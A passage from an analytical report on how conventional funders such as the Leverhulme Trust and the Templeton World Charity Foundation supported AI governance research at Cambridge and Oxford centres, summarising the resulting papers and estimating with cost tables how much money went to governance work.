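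The amount requested is an often overlooked factor. TWCF's grant was little more than a third the size of the failed European bid, which was for much the same people and a closely related programme. A funder with doubts about a new field can try it for three years at that price. The Leverhulme award was much larger, but the Trust had already decided to spend that much on each of its new centres, so Cambridge did not have to persuade it that AI deserved an unusually large sum.

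Chance probably also played a part. In the American experiment, differences between the proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between the reviewers explained another 19%. The choice of reviewers can therefore decide whether a bid near the cut-off succeeds. CSER's applications to the European Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council both seem to have been near the cut-off in 2013. With slightly different reviewers, conventional funders might have started funding a programme on existential risk two years sooner, or the Leverhulme Trust might have picked another university's idea in 2015.

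Luck may have played a part, but timing and the new competition best explain the Leverhulme grant, because they had changed most since 2013. Established AI researchers also made the bid hard to dismiss. Rees's reputation, the broad subject and the modest cost are more convincing explanations for TWCF's decision than the public mood. Martin's support for FHI is the simplest to explain, since he wanted research on the future and Bostrom was in Oxford asking to do it.

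## What governance research did the grants produce?

The Leverhulme Trust and TWCF mostly paid for researchers' time. Those researchers wrote about malicious uses of AI, talk of an AI race, the weakness of ethical principles, and ways for outsiders to check what AI companies say about their systems. Most of this work deals with AI that already existed or that the researchers expected within a few years. Only a little is specifically about machines at or above human level. Other funders also paid for much of the work, so matching grants with publications takes some care.

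### Following the money into publications

Academic papers often end with a note crediting whoever paid for the research. An unusually detailed one comes from Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a paper in *Science* on how AI developers could earn the public's trust. Eight of the twelve authors credit a funder:

| Author | Workplace | Funders credited |
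|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | CSER | Isaac Newton Trust; TWCF |
| Haydn Belfield | CSER and CFI | Casey and Family Foundation |
| Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Adrian Weller | CFI, Cambridge's engineering department and the Alan Turing Institute | A Turing AI Fellowship; the Alan Turing Institute; the Leverhulme Trust, through CFI |
| Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | Open Philanthropy, with support from FHI |
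| Igor Krawczuk | Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, Lausanne | European Research Council |
| David Krueger | Mila, Montreal, and Cambridge's engineering department | Open Philanthropy |

TWCF, the Leverhulme Trust, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI could each list this paper as research they funded. If each of the twelve authors gets an equal share of the credit and divides it equally between their own funders, TWCF gets one twenty-fourth and Leverhulme one thirty-sixth, or about 7% between them. This method probably gives TWCF too little, because Avin's name comes first, ahead of two groups of equal contributors. The note doesn't specify how much of anyone's time each funder paid for, so any formula is arbitrary.

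Many publications have only a brief funding acknowledgement or none at all. The authors' affiliations are the next best evidence, but CSER and CFI shared staff, and each had several sources of income. A CFI affiliation makes a link to Leverhulme money likely, because the Trust's grant set up the centre. A CSER affiliation is weaker evidence of a link to TWCF, because Tallinn and others also funded that centre.

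The project pages of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) are another guide, though a rough one. The page for the first TWCF project lists about thirty outputs, none with "artificial intelligence" in its title. They include papers on supervolcanoes, chemical weapons, collapsing ecosystems and how to combine experts' forecasts, as well as videos of conference talks. The page for the second project includes two papers on uses of AI, in space travel and in advice for farmers. This range of topics fits the broad purpose of both grants. But Avin's paper shows that some of TWCF's money did reach AI governance.

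### Malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors. Seven were at FHI and four at CSER, one of whom also belonged to CFI. It credited only the Future of Life Institute as a funder, so on a strict reading of the funding note, AI-risk donors funded the work. The Cambridge centres contributed staff, including Avin, one of the two corresponding authors.

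The report describes three ways AI changes threats. It makes existing attacks cheaper, so more people can carry them out against more targets. It makes new attacks possible, such as directing thousands of tiny drones at once. And it can make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Email fraudsters, for example, have usually had to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and spending hours on a convincing message to one. A program that can write convincing messages removes that trade-off.

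Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers let the risk of misuse influence what they study. They wanted the field to copy good practice from computer security and to involve more kinds of expert. Because they disagreed about a good deal, they left for further study whether researchers should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and whether developers should sometimes give outsiders controlled access to a system instead of releasing it.

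The report makes no firm prediction about whether attackers or defenders would win in the end. It says that governments and large companies are likely to get good defences first, leaving small firms, poorer countries and individuals exposed, and that protecting people from manipulation will probably be harder than protecting computers from hacking.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was limited to technology that existed or was plausible within five years, although many specialists in long-term risk helped write it. It left out two dangers that it called real and urgent: developers neglecting safety to beat their rivals, and conflicts escalating because autonomous weapons react too fast. More advanced AI appears mainly in the conclusion, which warns that someone might take a very capable system and give it dangerous new goals.

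### The dangers of talking about a race

Stephen Cave of CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, the executive directors of the two Cambridge centres, address the first of those omitted dangers in a shorter paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper distinguishes a real race to develop AI from the habit of describing AI development as a race. A real race gives developers a reason to skimp on safety and could make conflict between countries more likely. Describing AI development as a race is also risky. If one government announces that it must win, for instance, others may speed up their own programmes even if nobody was racing before.

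Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that talk of an AI race reflects real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They ask what AI researchers could do about the risks, and look for ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

The paper won a prize at the conference where it was presented, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award*. The Partnership on AI, whose members include the leading AI companies, sponsored the prize. The first task CFI set itself under the Leverhulme grant was to hire an executive director. Cave held that post, so the paper is one of the closer links between the grant and research on governing powerful AI.

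### Joining near-term and long-term concerns

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh then wrote a two-page comment for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). It describes the people studying near-term and long-term issues as two communities that rarely interacted.

They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies, because rules, research directions and working relationships can last a long time. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect lending software will already have trained staff and legal powers when much more capable systems arrive. They add that people worried about the present can use the other group's forecasts and its plans for different possible futures. The publisher's page for the comment lists no funder, so its link to the grants is again through its authors' jobs.

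The idea also appeared outside Cambridge. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" reconcile around their shared interest in AI. Matthijs Maas, who worked at CSER, and Charlotte Stix, who had helped with research at CFI, later suggested a way to do this in *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021). They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, someone worried about racist algorithms and someone worried about losing control of machines could both support compulsory audits without settling which danger is greater. But they could still disagree about what the auditors should look for, and the agreement might then break down.

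Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that "long-term" had by then come to cover developments with lasting consequences, such as shifts in power between countries, as well as those far in the future. This made it easier for a centre to describe work on current AI as part of a long-term programme.

### The limits of ethical principles

Around 2017, companies, professional bodies and governments began publishing lists of principles for AI. Nearly all called for AI to serve the common good, respect privacy and treat people fairly. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argued that such lists were useful but far too general to guide decisions. All four authors worked at CFI.

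They drew on medical ethics, where people had argued about principles for decades. One problem is that people interpret the same word differently, so almost everyone favours fairness but they disagree deeply about what is fair. Another is that a phrase such as "the benefit of humanity" attracts wide support because it commits nobody to anything. The apparent consensus may also be shallow, since the groups drawing up the lists could have been reading the same papers and copying one another.

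The most practical difficulty is that principles conflict. A committee of Britain's House of Lords had said that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can produce a full explanation of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues pointed out that some programs that could not do this could diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors. Following the committee's rule would mean giving up the better diagnoses, and some patients might die as a result.

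They recommended directly studying such conflicts, which they called tensions. They also wanted better evidence on how people were using AI and which trade-offs the affected groups would accept. Some tensions are true trade-offs, where more of one good always means less of another. Others exist only because of the technology or institutions of the time, and better methods might remove them. For instance, the most accurate systems were hard to understand, so researchers had started trying to build systems that were both accurate and understandable.

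A longer companion report, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), turned this into a plan for future research. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, funded it. In the foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, Cave welcomed the public discussion of principles but said that "principles alone are not enough". The report's funding note does not justify counting it as a product of the Leverhulme grant. The Nuffield funding does suggest that a centre founded with one conventional grant could win another, at least for work on present-day AI.

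### Checking what developers say

Principles are also hard to enforce, because people outside a company can seldom tell whether it follows them. To address this problem, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI developers need to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that outsiders can test against evidence. It compares AI with air travel, where passengers trust the rules, inspections and technology that make flying safe rather than the aircraft manufacturer's advertising.

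The report had 59 authors and came out of a workshop in April 2019. Two of its five lead authors, Avin and Belfield, belonged to both CSER and CFI, and two others worked at OpenAI. The acknowledgements list dozens of people but no funder.

It makes ten recommendations in three groups. Four are about institutions:

- independent auditing
- "red team" exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses
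- rewards for outsiders who discover bias or safety problems
- sharing information about accidents and other incidents

Three of the recommendations are about software, including one to keep detailed records of how developers built a system. The last three are about hardware. One is for an AI laboratory to measure exactly how much computing power a single project uses. An auditor could compare this figure with the company's total computing power and notice if a large amount was going to an undisclosed project. Another is for governments to pay for more computing power for universities, so that researchers with no financial interest can test companies' statements.

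One question behind the report was how a developer could be sure its competitors would follow good practice and not cut corners. This connects the report with the paper on races, because rivals that can check each other have less reason to rush.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged limits to their approach. Narrow statements are easier to test than broad ones, so a company might be able to prove that its system passed a particular test but not that the system is safe. Customers and governments may never ask for the evidence. Even if someone shows that a company's statement is false, the people harmed may lack the power to make the company change. They concluded that regulation would still be necessary.

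The 2021 *Science* paper by Avin and colleagues is an updated summary that keeps the seven institutional and software proposals and drops the three on hardware. It gives more attention to incentives, such as why a company hides its accidents when reporting them would make it look worse than competitors that keep quiet. A trusted third party could collect the reports anonymously until the law requires every company to share them. By the time the paper appeared, parts of the plan were already in use. Twitter had offered rewards in July 2021 for finding bias in the software that cropped users' pictures, and a public database had collected more than 100 AI incidents.

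### The shared programme on AI futures

Several of the Cambridge authors worked in AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme that CFI and CSER run jointly. It aims to make AI's long-term effects safe and beneficial by studying possible effects, designing ways to influence them and working with policymakers to put these into practice.

AI:FAR's *Research themes* gives examples of its work from around 2020. Some of it was about advanced AI. In "Canaries in Technology Mines", which won a workshop prize, Cremer and Whittlestone looked for technical milestones that might warn of transformative progress. Other researchers mapped which safety problems arise from which ways of building AI. The team also studied the use of AI against Covid-19, and the anthropologist Alexa Hagerty ran discussions with people in industry and a project on what the public thinks of software that tries to recognise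 emotions. The programme says it now concentrates on powerful general-purpose systems and the companies and others developing them.

Its director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned with Cave in 2018 that talk of an AI race could help to cause one. In "Most dangerous fiction", he also disputes whether China is racing, writing that the story of it racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this in a discussion of how to avoid such a race, and also cites "When the chips are down", which he wrote with three colleagues. His argument could date quickly, because *Triple Risk* also cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

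Ó hÉigeartaigh also leads several projects on cooperation with Chinese researchers and co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. So the programme's more recent work is closer to the governance of very advanced AI than most of what the Cambridge centres published in their first few years.

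### Autonomous weapons

The regulation of autonomous weapons was one of CFI's first projects, and its researchers also discussed the subject in work on other topics. Whittlestone and colleagues used companies' promises not to develop technology for such weapons as an example of a principle specific enough to hold people to. They added that this specificity had drawbacks, since the promises applied to only one sector and many people disagreed with them.

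The 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI included experts on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Its report covered how terrorists might adapt ordinary drones, a different problem from how armies should use autonomous weapons. CSaP lists Martina Kunz as a CFI research associate in international AI governance, the field that would cover any treaty on such weapons.

### Did any of it reach policymakers?

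According to his profile, Ó hÉigeartaigh has advised the OECD, the United Nations and the British government, up to ministerial level, on AI risks and global catastrophes. This is good evidence that officials wanted his advice, but it doesn't show whether they followed it.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's research roadmap, *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence*, is more clearly connected to a particular decision. According to the roadmap, the Nuffield Foundation commissioned it to inform the strategy of the new Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The institute does research but has no power to make rules.

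Avin and colleagues pointed out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law included incident sharing, audit trails and independent auditors. All three had been in the previous year's report, but they were also familiar from other industries, so the Commission could easily have found them elsewhere. Avin and colleagues didn't claim credit for their inclusion.

CSER's researchers also wrote for official bodies on wider subjects. The outputs of the first TWCF project include evidence from Bostrom, Belfield and Sam Hilton on plans for a new British research agency. During the second, Kemp and others wrote two reports for the World Health Organization on new technologies and their possible misuse. In 2020 Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and four others published a report with the Alan Turing Institute on protecting informed decision-making in democracies. The Trust & Technology Initiative's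 *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* cites that report. This work shows that the researchers had good access to government, but there is little evidence that they changed a law or policy on AI.

### The agenda at Oxford

Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, which began inside FHI and later became the separate Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), grew mainly with money from AI-risk donors. Its agenda leaned more towards political science. A reading list by Zwetsloot (2018), on which Dafoe commented, shows what newcomers to its work on international security were supposed to learn. The list takes the traditional concerns of people who study nuclear weapons and applies them to AI: how states bargain, check that others are keeping an agreement, signal their intentions and deter attack.

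GovAI's researchers also surveyed machine learning researchers about governing AI and how fast they expected it to improve. The results appear in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Both papers credit an Open Philanthropy grant for research at Oxford on "the Global Politics of AI", as well as the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Defense Department funds social science. The second also credits fellowships from the OECD and a Canadian research organisation. Oxford's agenda, like Cambridge's, was therefore funded partly by conventional funders and partly by AI-risk donors.

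Cambridge's agenda focused less on relations between states. Its researchers were more likely to study ethical principles, public debate, or AI alongside volcanoes and pandemics. The two agendas overlapped most on races between developers and ways to verify what others are doing, which are also the subjects most relevant to very advanced AI.

### Did conventional money widen the field?

The case that the grants produced governance research rests mainly on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Its researchers come from subjects as different as machine learning, literary studies and design, according to the centre's *About the project*. Some of them studied who appears in people's ideas about AI and who is missing. Cave and Dihal wrote about race in *The Whiteness of AI*, and workshops on AI narratives funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation collected stories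 from parts of the world often overlooked in American and European debates.

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) questioned an assumption behind the field. He connected the ethics of AI with the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism, and argued that treating intelligence as a right to dominate encourages fears of superintelligence. People who believe that cleverer beings naturally rule over others will expect a machine cleverer than people to rule over them. A very capable machine could still be dangerous whatever its critics believe about intelligence, so the argument doesn't show that the fears are mistaken. An AI-risk donor would have had little reason to seek out such a paper, but it fitted well in a centre in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities.

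Critics of AI-risk funding see a gap that work like this could fill. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny pushes aside questions about democracy, the environment and corporate accountability. It cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. But it also cites Britain's Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI do what people intend, which governments, companies and philanthropists all support. Funders other than AI-risk donors also pay for technical AI safety research, so new kinds of funder may not bring new subjects.

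The main objection is that many of the same people and ideas appear on both sides. Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI before he ran CSER. Dafoe and several FHI colleagues helped write the 2020 report on verifying developers' claims. Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI wrote about near-term and long-term research together, and GovAI lists their paper on its website. Zwetsloot thanked Maas for comments on the Oxford reading list, and Maas later worked at CSER. The funding also overlapped, as AI:FAR received $280,000 from Tallinn in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI*.

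Concern about narrow perspectives extended beyond conventionally funded researchers. The 2020 report, with two lead authors at OpenAI, said that Western academics and technology workers had written many of the principles and might not represent humanity as a whole. The objection is persuasive for research on AI races, audits and powerful AI, where Oxford and Cambridge had become almost one community. It is much weaker for the work on stories, race and the history of intelligence, where the Leverhulme money supported people who would probably not have joined the field through FHI.

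### Cremer and Kemp's complaint

Whose ideas get funded became a matter of public argument in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who had worked at CSER, criticised the whole study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field depended too much on one flawed and risky approach and needed more varied definitions and methods. They also set out how much of its money came from a few rich people. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to FHI and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. It had also given $55 million to set up one centre at Georgetown University, more than twelve times what TWCF gave CSER in its two grants.

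A donor can influence research without asking for anything. If most of a field's grants come from a few sources, a researcher who wants another job has a reason to avoid criticising those donors' ideas. Cremer and Kemp said they had experienced this themselves. While writing their paper, they fell out with friends, collaborators and mentors over whether to publish it, and over whether effective altruist funders might then refuse to support them or their institutions. Their account is good evidence that people in the field were afraid of losing funding, but it doesn't show that any donor punished them.

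Some effective altruists replied that the paper had provoked hostility because it covered too much, made too many claims without defending them and ignored obvious answers. But one of these critics agreed that more varied funders would be good for everybody. Others said that their movement was unusually willing to discuss criticism, and that this case was an exception. Defenders of the existing system also objected to giving the movement's members a say over grants, arguing that the money belongs to the donors.

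Other critics of the movement answered that a lack of further cases proves little, because people afraid to speak leave no record of what they would have said. Some of Cremer's proposals gained support after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* called several of the proposals, including protection for whistleblowers, obviously worthwhile, but said making funding decisions more democratic would be more complicated.

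Both critics had links to conventionally funded research. CSER lists publications by Kemp under both TWCF projects, and Cremer wrote her paper on warning signs with Whittlestone at CFI. These links may have given them other colleagues and employers to turn to. But they still worried about what AI-risk donors might do to their institutions, which suggests that a few conventional grants had not convinced them that those institutions were independent. Academic funders also influence the institutions they support, as FHI had found when it relied on their grants.

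## How much of the money went to governance research?

Conventional funders gave the Oxford and Cambridge centres about £18 million in grants of known size, and probably about £4 million of that paid for research on governing AI. The figure could be as low as £2 million or as high as £7 million, because none of the funders seems to have published a breakdown by topic, so an estimate has to start from project lists, job advertisements and the cost of employing a researcher.

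### The grants side by side

| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Dates | Per year | Was governing AI a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust | CFI | Up to £10m | 2016–2026 | £1m | Partly: two of six first projects |
| TWCF | CSER, first grant | $2.74m (£1.83m) | 2015–2018 | £0.61m | As one example of a risky technology |
| TWCF | CSER, second grant | $1.61m (£1.24m) | 2019–2022 | £0.41m | As one example of a global risk |
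| TWCF | CFI, Global AI Narratives | $0.23m (£0.18m) | 2018–2021 | £0.07m | Indirectly, through reports for policymakers |
| TWCF | Jesus College conferences | $0.20m (£0.15m) | 2017–2019 | £0.08m | No |
| Martin School | FHI, first grant | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | £0.2m | No |
| Martin School | FHI, future technology | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | £0.3m–£0.4m | No, though it covered technology's social effects |
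| Amlin | FHI | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | £0.3m | No |
| European Research Council | FHI | €2m (£1.4m) | 2015–2021 | About £0.3m | AI was one of three case studies |

The conversions use approximate exchange rates from the time of each grant. The rate for late 2015 is $1.50 to the pound, because the Future of Life Institute valued the £10 million for CFI at about $15 million. The later dollar grants use rates between $1.27 and $1.30 to the pound, and the euro grant uses €1.40.

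The nine grants total £18.2 million, of which CFI accounts for 55%. None of them had AI governance as its main purpose.

The table leaves out the Leverhulme Trust's grant to FHI for population ethics, which wasn't about AI. It also leaves out several of CSER's other funders, so the real total is somewhat higher. CSER has thanked the Isaac Newton Trust and the Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations, among others, without saying how much each gave.

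### What the accounts show

The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021* (2021) breaks down £137.5 million of awards by scheme, such as project grants and fellowships, with a single line for research centres. The Trust requires annual reports from holders of multi-year grants and grades the final one, so it presumably knows a good deal about how CFI spent its money. The published accounts don't include those details.

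The Trust's accounts suggest that "up to £10 million" meant the full £10 million. The Trust records a grant in full in the year it makes the award. In 2021 it chose three new centres, again for "up to £10 million" each, and recorded exactly £30 million, so it must have entered each at the maximum. It had little reason to treat the four 2015 centres differently.

A centre could still spend less than the Trust had set aside. When a grant closes, the Trust writes back whatever is left over. Its adjustments to earlier awards came to £1.6 million in 2021 and £2.6 million in 2020, between 1% and 3% of the new awards in those years, so large underspends seem to be rare. Every centre also has a review after five years, so the second half of the money was not entirely certain.

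TWCF's public pages give the total, the dates and a summary of each project, but no budget. The figures for FHI show who gave the money but not how its researchers spent their time.

### What a researcher costs

In 2014, FHI quoted Beckstead a full cost of £77,000 for a year of one researcher's time. The bare cost was about £55,000, which covered salary, payroll tax, pension, office rent and an £8,000 charge for the university's infrastructure.

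The higher figure suits a research centre better, because a centre also needs staff to organise workshops and handle its finances. It also matches FHI's budget of £700,000 a year for nine researchers, or about £77,800 each. Professors cost much more than this, so a project that paid for a professor's time would get fewer years of research for the same money.

### A worked example: CFI

Two of CFI's first six projects, on responsible innovation and autonomous weapons, concerned governance. If all six shared £10 million equally, these two would get £3.33 million over ten years. At £77,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 43 researcher-years, or just over four full-time researchers for the decade. FHI estimated that a researcher typically wrote about four papers a year, so they might produce about 170 papers, or fewer if they also spent time advising governments.

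Every step in this calculation is open to question. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Money for governance | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal projects, £10m in total | £3.3m | 43 |
| Governance projects half the size of the others | £2.0m | 26 |
| Governance projects twice the size of the others | £5.0m | 65 |
| Ten equal projects, two on governance | £2.0m | 26 |
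| The Trust paid only £8m | £2.7m | 35 |
| Autonomous weapons don't count | £1.7m | 22 |
| Costs rose 3% a year after 2014 | £3.3m | 35 |
| A researcher cost only £55,000 | £3.3m | 61 |

In the second row, the four other projects count as one share each and the two governance projects as half a share each, so governance has one share in five. Price later put the number of projects at ten. If so, the same two might have been only a fifth of the work.

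The estimate of governance research depends much more on how CFI divided the money than on whether it reached the ceiling. A shortfall of £2 million, which would be very large by the standard of the Trust's accounts, would reduce the estimate by only eight or nine researcher-years, while halving the size of the governance projects would reduce it by 17.

A third of the grant is a reasonable middle estimate for governance, though the split was probably uneven. Russell's group at Berkeley got about a tenth of the grant and did mostly technical work, which would leave less for governance. But CFI's staff wrote about AI races, ethical principles and checking companies' claims. Much of that work belongs to governance but doesn't obviously fall under either of the two projects, so governance's share could also be larger.

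The row that excludes work on autonomous weapons, a near-term problem, matters to readers mainly interested in very advanced AI. Without that work, CFI's governance research falls to 22 researcher-years, and the remaining project wasn't entirely about the long term either.

### The same exercise for CSER

AI was only one of the risks in CSER's two TWCF projects, so calculating the share spent on AI governance requires knowing how much of the work was about governance and how much of that was about AI.

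One of the three research posts under the first grant was about regulation, and AI was one of its three example technologies. If the posts cost the same and the researcher gave each technology equal time, one ninth of the money went to research on governing AI, or about £200,000 of the Templeton World Charity Foundation's £1.83 million.

Policy was one of the second project's three strands, and AI was one of the Templeton World Charity Foundation's three example risks, so the share is again a ninth, or about £140,000. Together the two grants would have paid for £340,000 of research on governing AI, or 4.4 researcher-years.

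A ninth may be too low. Both projects were about managing risks, and one could fairly count nearly all of that work as governance. The estimate would then include the whole AI share, which at a third of the two grants is £1.0 million, or 13 researcher-years.

But it may also be too high, since few of the outputs CSER lists for the two projects are about AI. At 5%, the two grants paid for £150,000 of research, enough to employ one person for two years.

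### Low, middle and high estimates

The other grants add little. The estimates assume that FHI's first Martin School grant, the Amlin project and the Jesus College conferences paid for no research on governing AI. The remaining three need a guess each:

- For the Martin School's programme on future technology, governance gets nothing, a tenth or a quarter. *Superintelligence* discusses how rival developers might compete or cooperate, but that was a small part of the programme.
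- About a third of the European Research Council project's publications were on AI. The low estimate counts none of this as governance, the middle one half and the high one all of it.
- Global AI Narratives counts for nothing, half or everything, depending on whether research on public perceptions is governance research.

The low estimate for CFI assumes that two out of ten projects were on governance and that funding totalled £9 million. The middle estimate is the worked example. The high estimate assumes that governance research received half of £10 million.

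| Grant | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme to CFI | £1.80m | £3.33m | £5.00m |
| TWCF to CSER (both grants) | £0.15m | £0.34m | £1.02m |
| Martin School, future technology | £0 | £0.12m | £0.30m |
| European Research Council to FHI | £0 | £0.23m | £0.47m |
| TWCF, Global AI Narratives | £0 | £0.09m | £0.18m |
| Total | £1.95m | £4.11m | £6.97m |
| Share of the £18.2m | 11% | 23% | 38% |
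| Researcher-years at £77,000 | 25 | 53 | 91 |

CFI accounts for at least 70% of the money in every column, so a published budget for that centre would resolve most of the uncertainty. The low and high totals are more extreme than they look, because each assumes that all the guesses are wrong in the same direction.

The middle estimate includes money CFI was due to receive after 2022. If CFI spent the grant evenly from October 2016, it had used about £6.2 million by the end of 2022. Counting only that amount lowers the middle estimate to just under £3 million.

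### Three grants from AI-risk donors

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Humanity Institute £1 million between them for policy and technical research on machine intelligence, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. According to the application, as CSER quoted it, the research would cover the effects of AI that exceeds human abilities and "the policy responses that could best be used to mitigate the potential risks". None of the conventional grants focused so directly on these questions. If half the money went to policy research, that half paid for six or seven researcher-years.

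Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI, in March 2017, was less closely tied to governance. Of the £1.62 million, FHI planned to put £1 million into its reserves, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). The remaining £620,000 was for new junior staff, enough for eight researcher-years on any subject. The reserves let FHI offer someone a job without first waiting to hear about a grant.

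The 2018 package was far larger. Sandberg puts it at £13.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* puts it at up to £13.4 million over three years. That is about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what CFI could get from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million (about £9.4 million) of the package by January 2021 and made the rest conditional on hiring.

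Dafoe's Governance of AI Program was one of the three largest parts of the package, alongside biosecurity and a training scheme for young researchers. If each got a third of the committed money, governance received £3.1 million. That is close to the middle estimate for CFI, but it covered three years of work instead of ten.

Counting half of the 2015 grant and a third of the £620,000 for junior staff, these three awards come to about £3.8 million for governance, nearly as much as all the conventional grants together. The comparison slightly overstates the donors' support for governance research because, according to Sandberg, a large part of the 2018 money was never spent. The Faculty of Philosophy had too few administrators to hire people quickly, and later stopped hiring altogether.

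The AI-risk donors also made other grants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists at least three more to FHI, for doctoral students and the training scheme, which bring the total to nearly $20 million. Cremer and Kemp counted $55 million for a single centre at Georgetown, roughly ten times the middle estimate for all the conventional grants in the table combined. By the end of the period, conventional funders were paying for a small part of AI governance research.

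### How large was the whole field?

Several people have tried to add up AI safety funding, and each counted something different. The earliest detailed attempt is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar. He counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, including the safety teams at companies such as DeepMind. He left out near-term AI policy and ordinary computer science that might turn out to help. When only part of an organisation's work was relevant, he estimated that share.

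*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 post, collects some later figures and adds its own. It covers research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out subjects such as fairness, privacy and jobs. Its 2022 figures mostly cover the main effective altruist funds.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending by groups working on risk from superintelligence (Farquhar) |
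| 2015 | $3.28m | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56m | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5m | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | About $40m | Effective altruist spending on AI safety (80,000 Hours) |
| 2020 | $10m–$50m | Spending to reduce risk from AI (Toby Ord) |
| 2022 | About $117m | Grants by Open Philanthropy and three other funds |

The 2022 figure is the sum of $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Tallinn's money), about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and up to $32 million from the FTX Future Fund. The FTX figure is probably too high, because FTX collapsed that November and some recipients may never have received their money.

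None of these tallies gives a total for governance alone. Farquhar came closest with a category for "AI strategy". He thought it had grown by about 20% in 2016, while spending on the whole field doubled. He worried that non-technical work was falling behind, partly because it was less clear how to train people for it. A centre that employed philosophers and lawyers to study AI was therefore more valuable to the field in 2016 than one would guess from its share of the total.

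On the middle assumptions, the Leverhulme grant and the first TWCF grant paid for about £400,000 (a little over $500,000) of governance research in 2017, or about 5% of Farquhar's forecast for the whole field. In 2022 the Leverhulme grant and the second TWCF grant paid for slightly less, which was about 0.4% of the $117 million that the four funds in the later tally gave. Most of the money in both totals went to technical research, so conventional funders' share of governance funding alone must have been higher in both years, though it surely fell too.

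The totals also depend heavily on when the money is counted. Farquhar tried to count money when people spent it, whereas the 2022 figures mostly count grants when funders award them. If grants are counted when awarded, the whole $15 million Leverhulme grant belongs to 2015, and it is more than four times what Farquhar thought the entire field had spent that year. Spread over ten years, the grant averages $1.5 million a year.

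Spending is also a poor measure of how much work was done, because the cost of a researcher varied so much. Farquhar assumed that a safety researcher at a technology company cost $300,000 a year, including computing power. That is more than twice FHI's £77,000, so a pound from the Leverhulme Trust bought more of a researcher's time than a pound spent at DeepMind.

The later tally, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, probably leaves out most of the conventional money. It puts academic funding from outside effective altruism at about $1 million a year before 2023, with a possible range from $220,000 to $64 million. CFI alone could draw £1 million a year. Much of its work was on ethics or current AI, which the tally's definition excludes, but the governance share in the worked example would alone make up about 40% of the $1 million.

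## What were the limits of this funding, and did it last?

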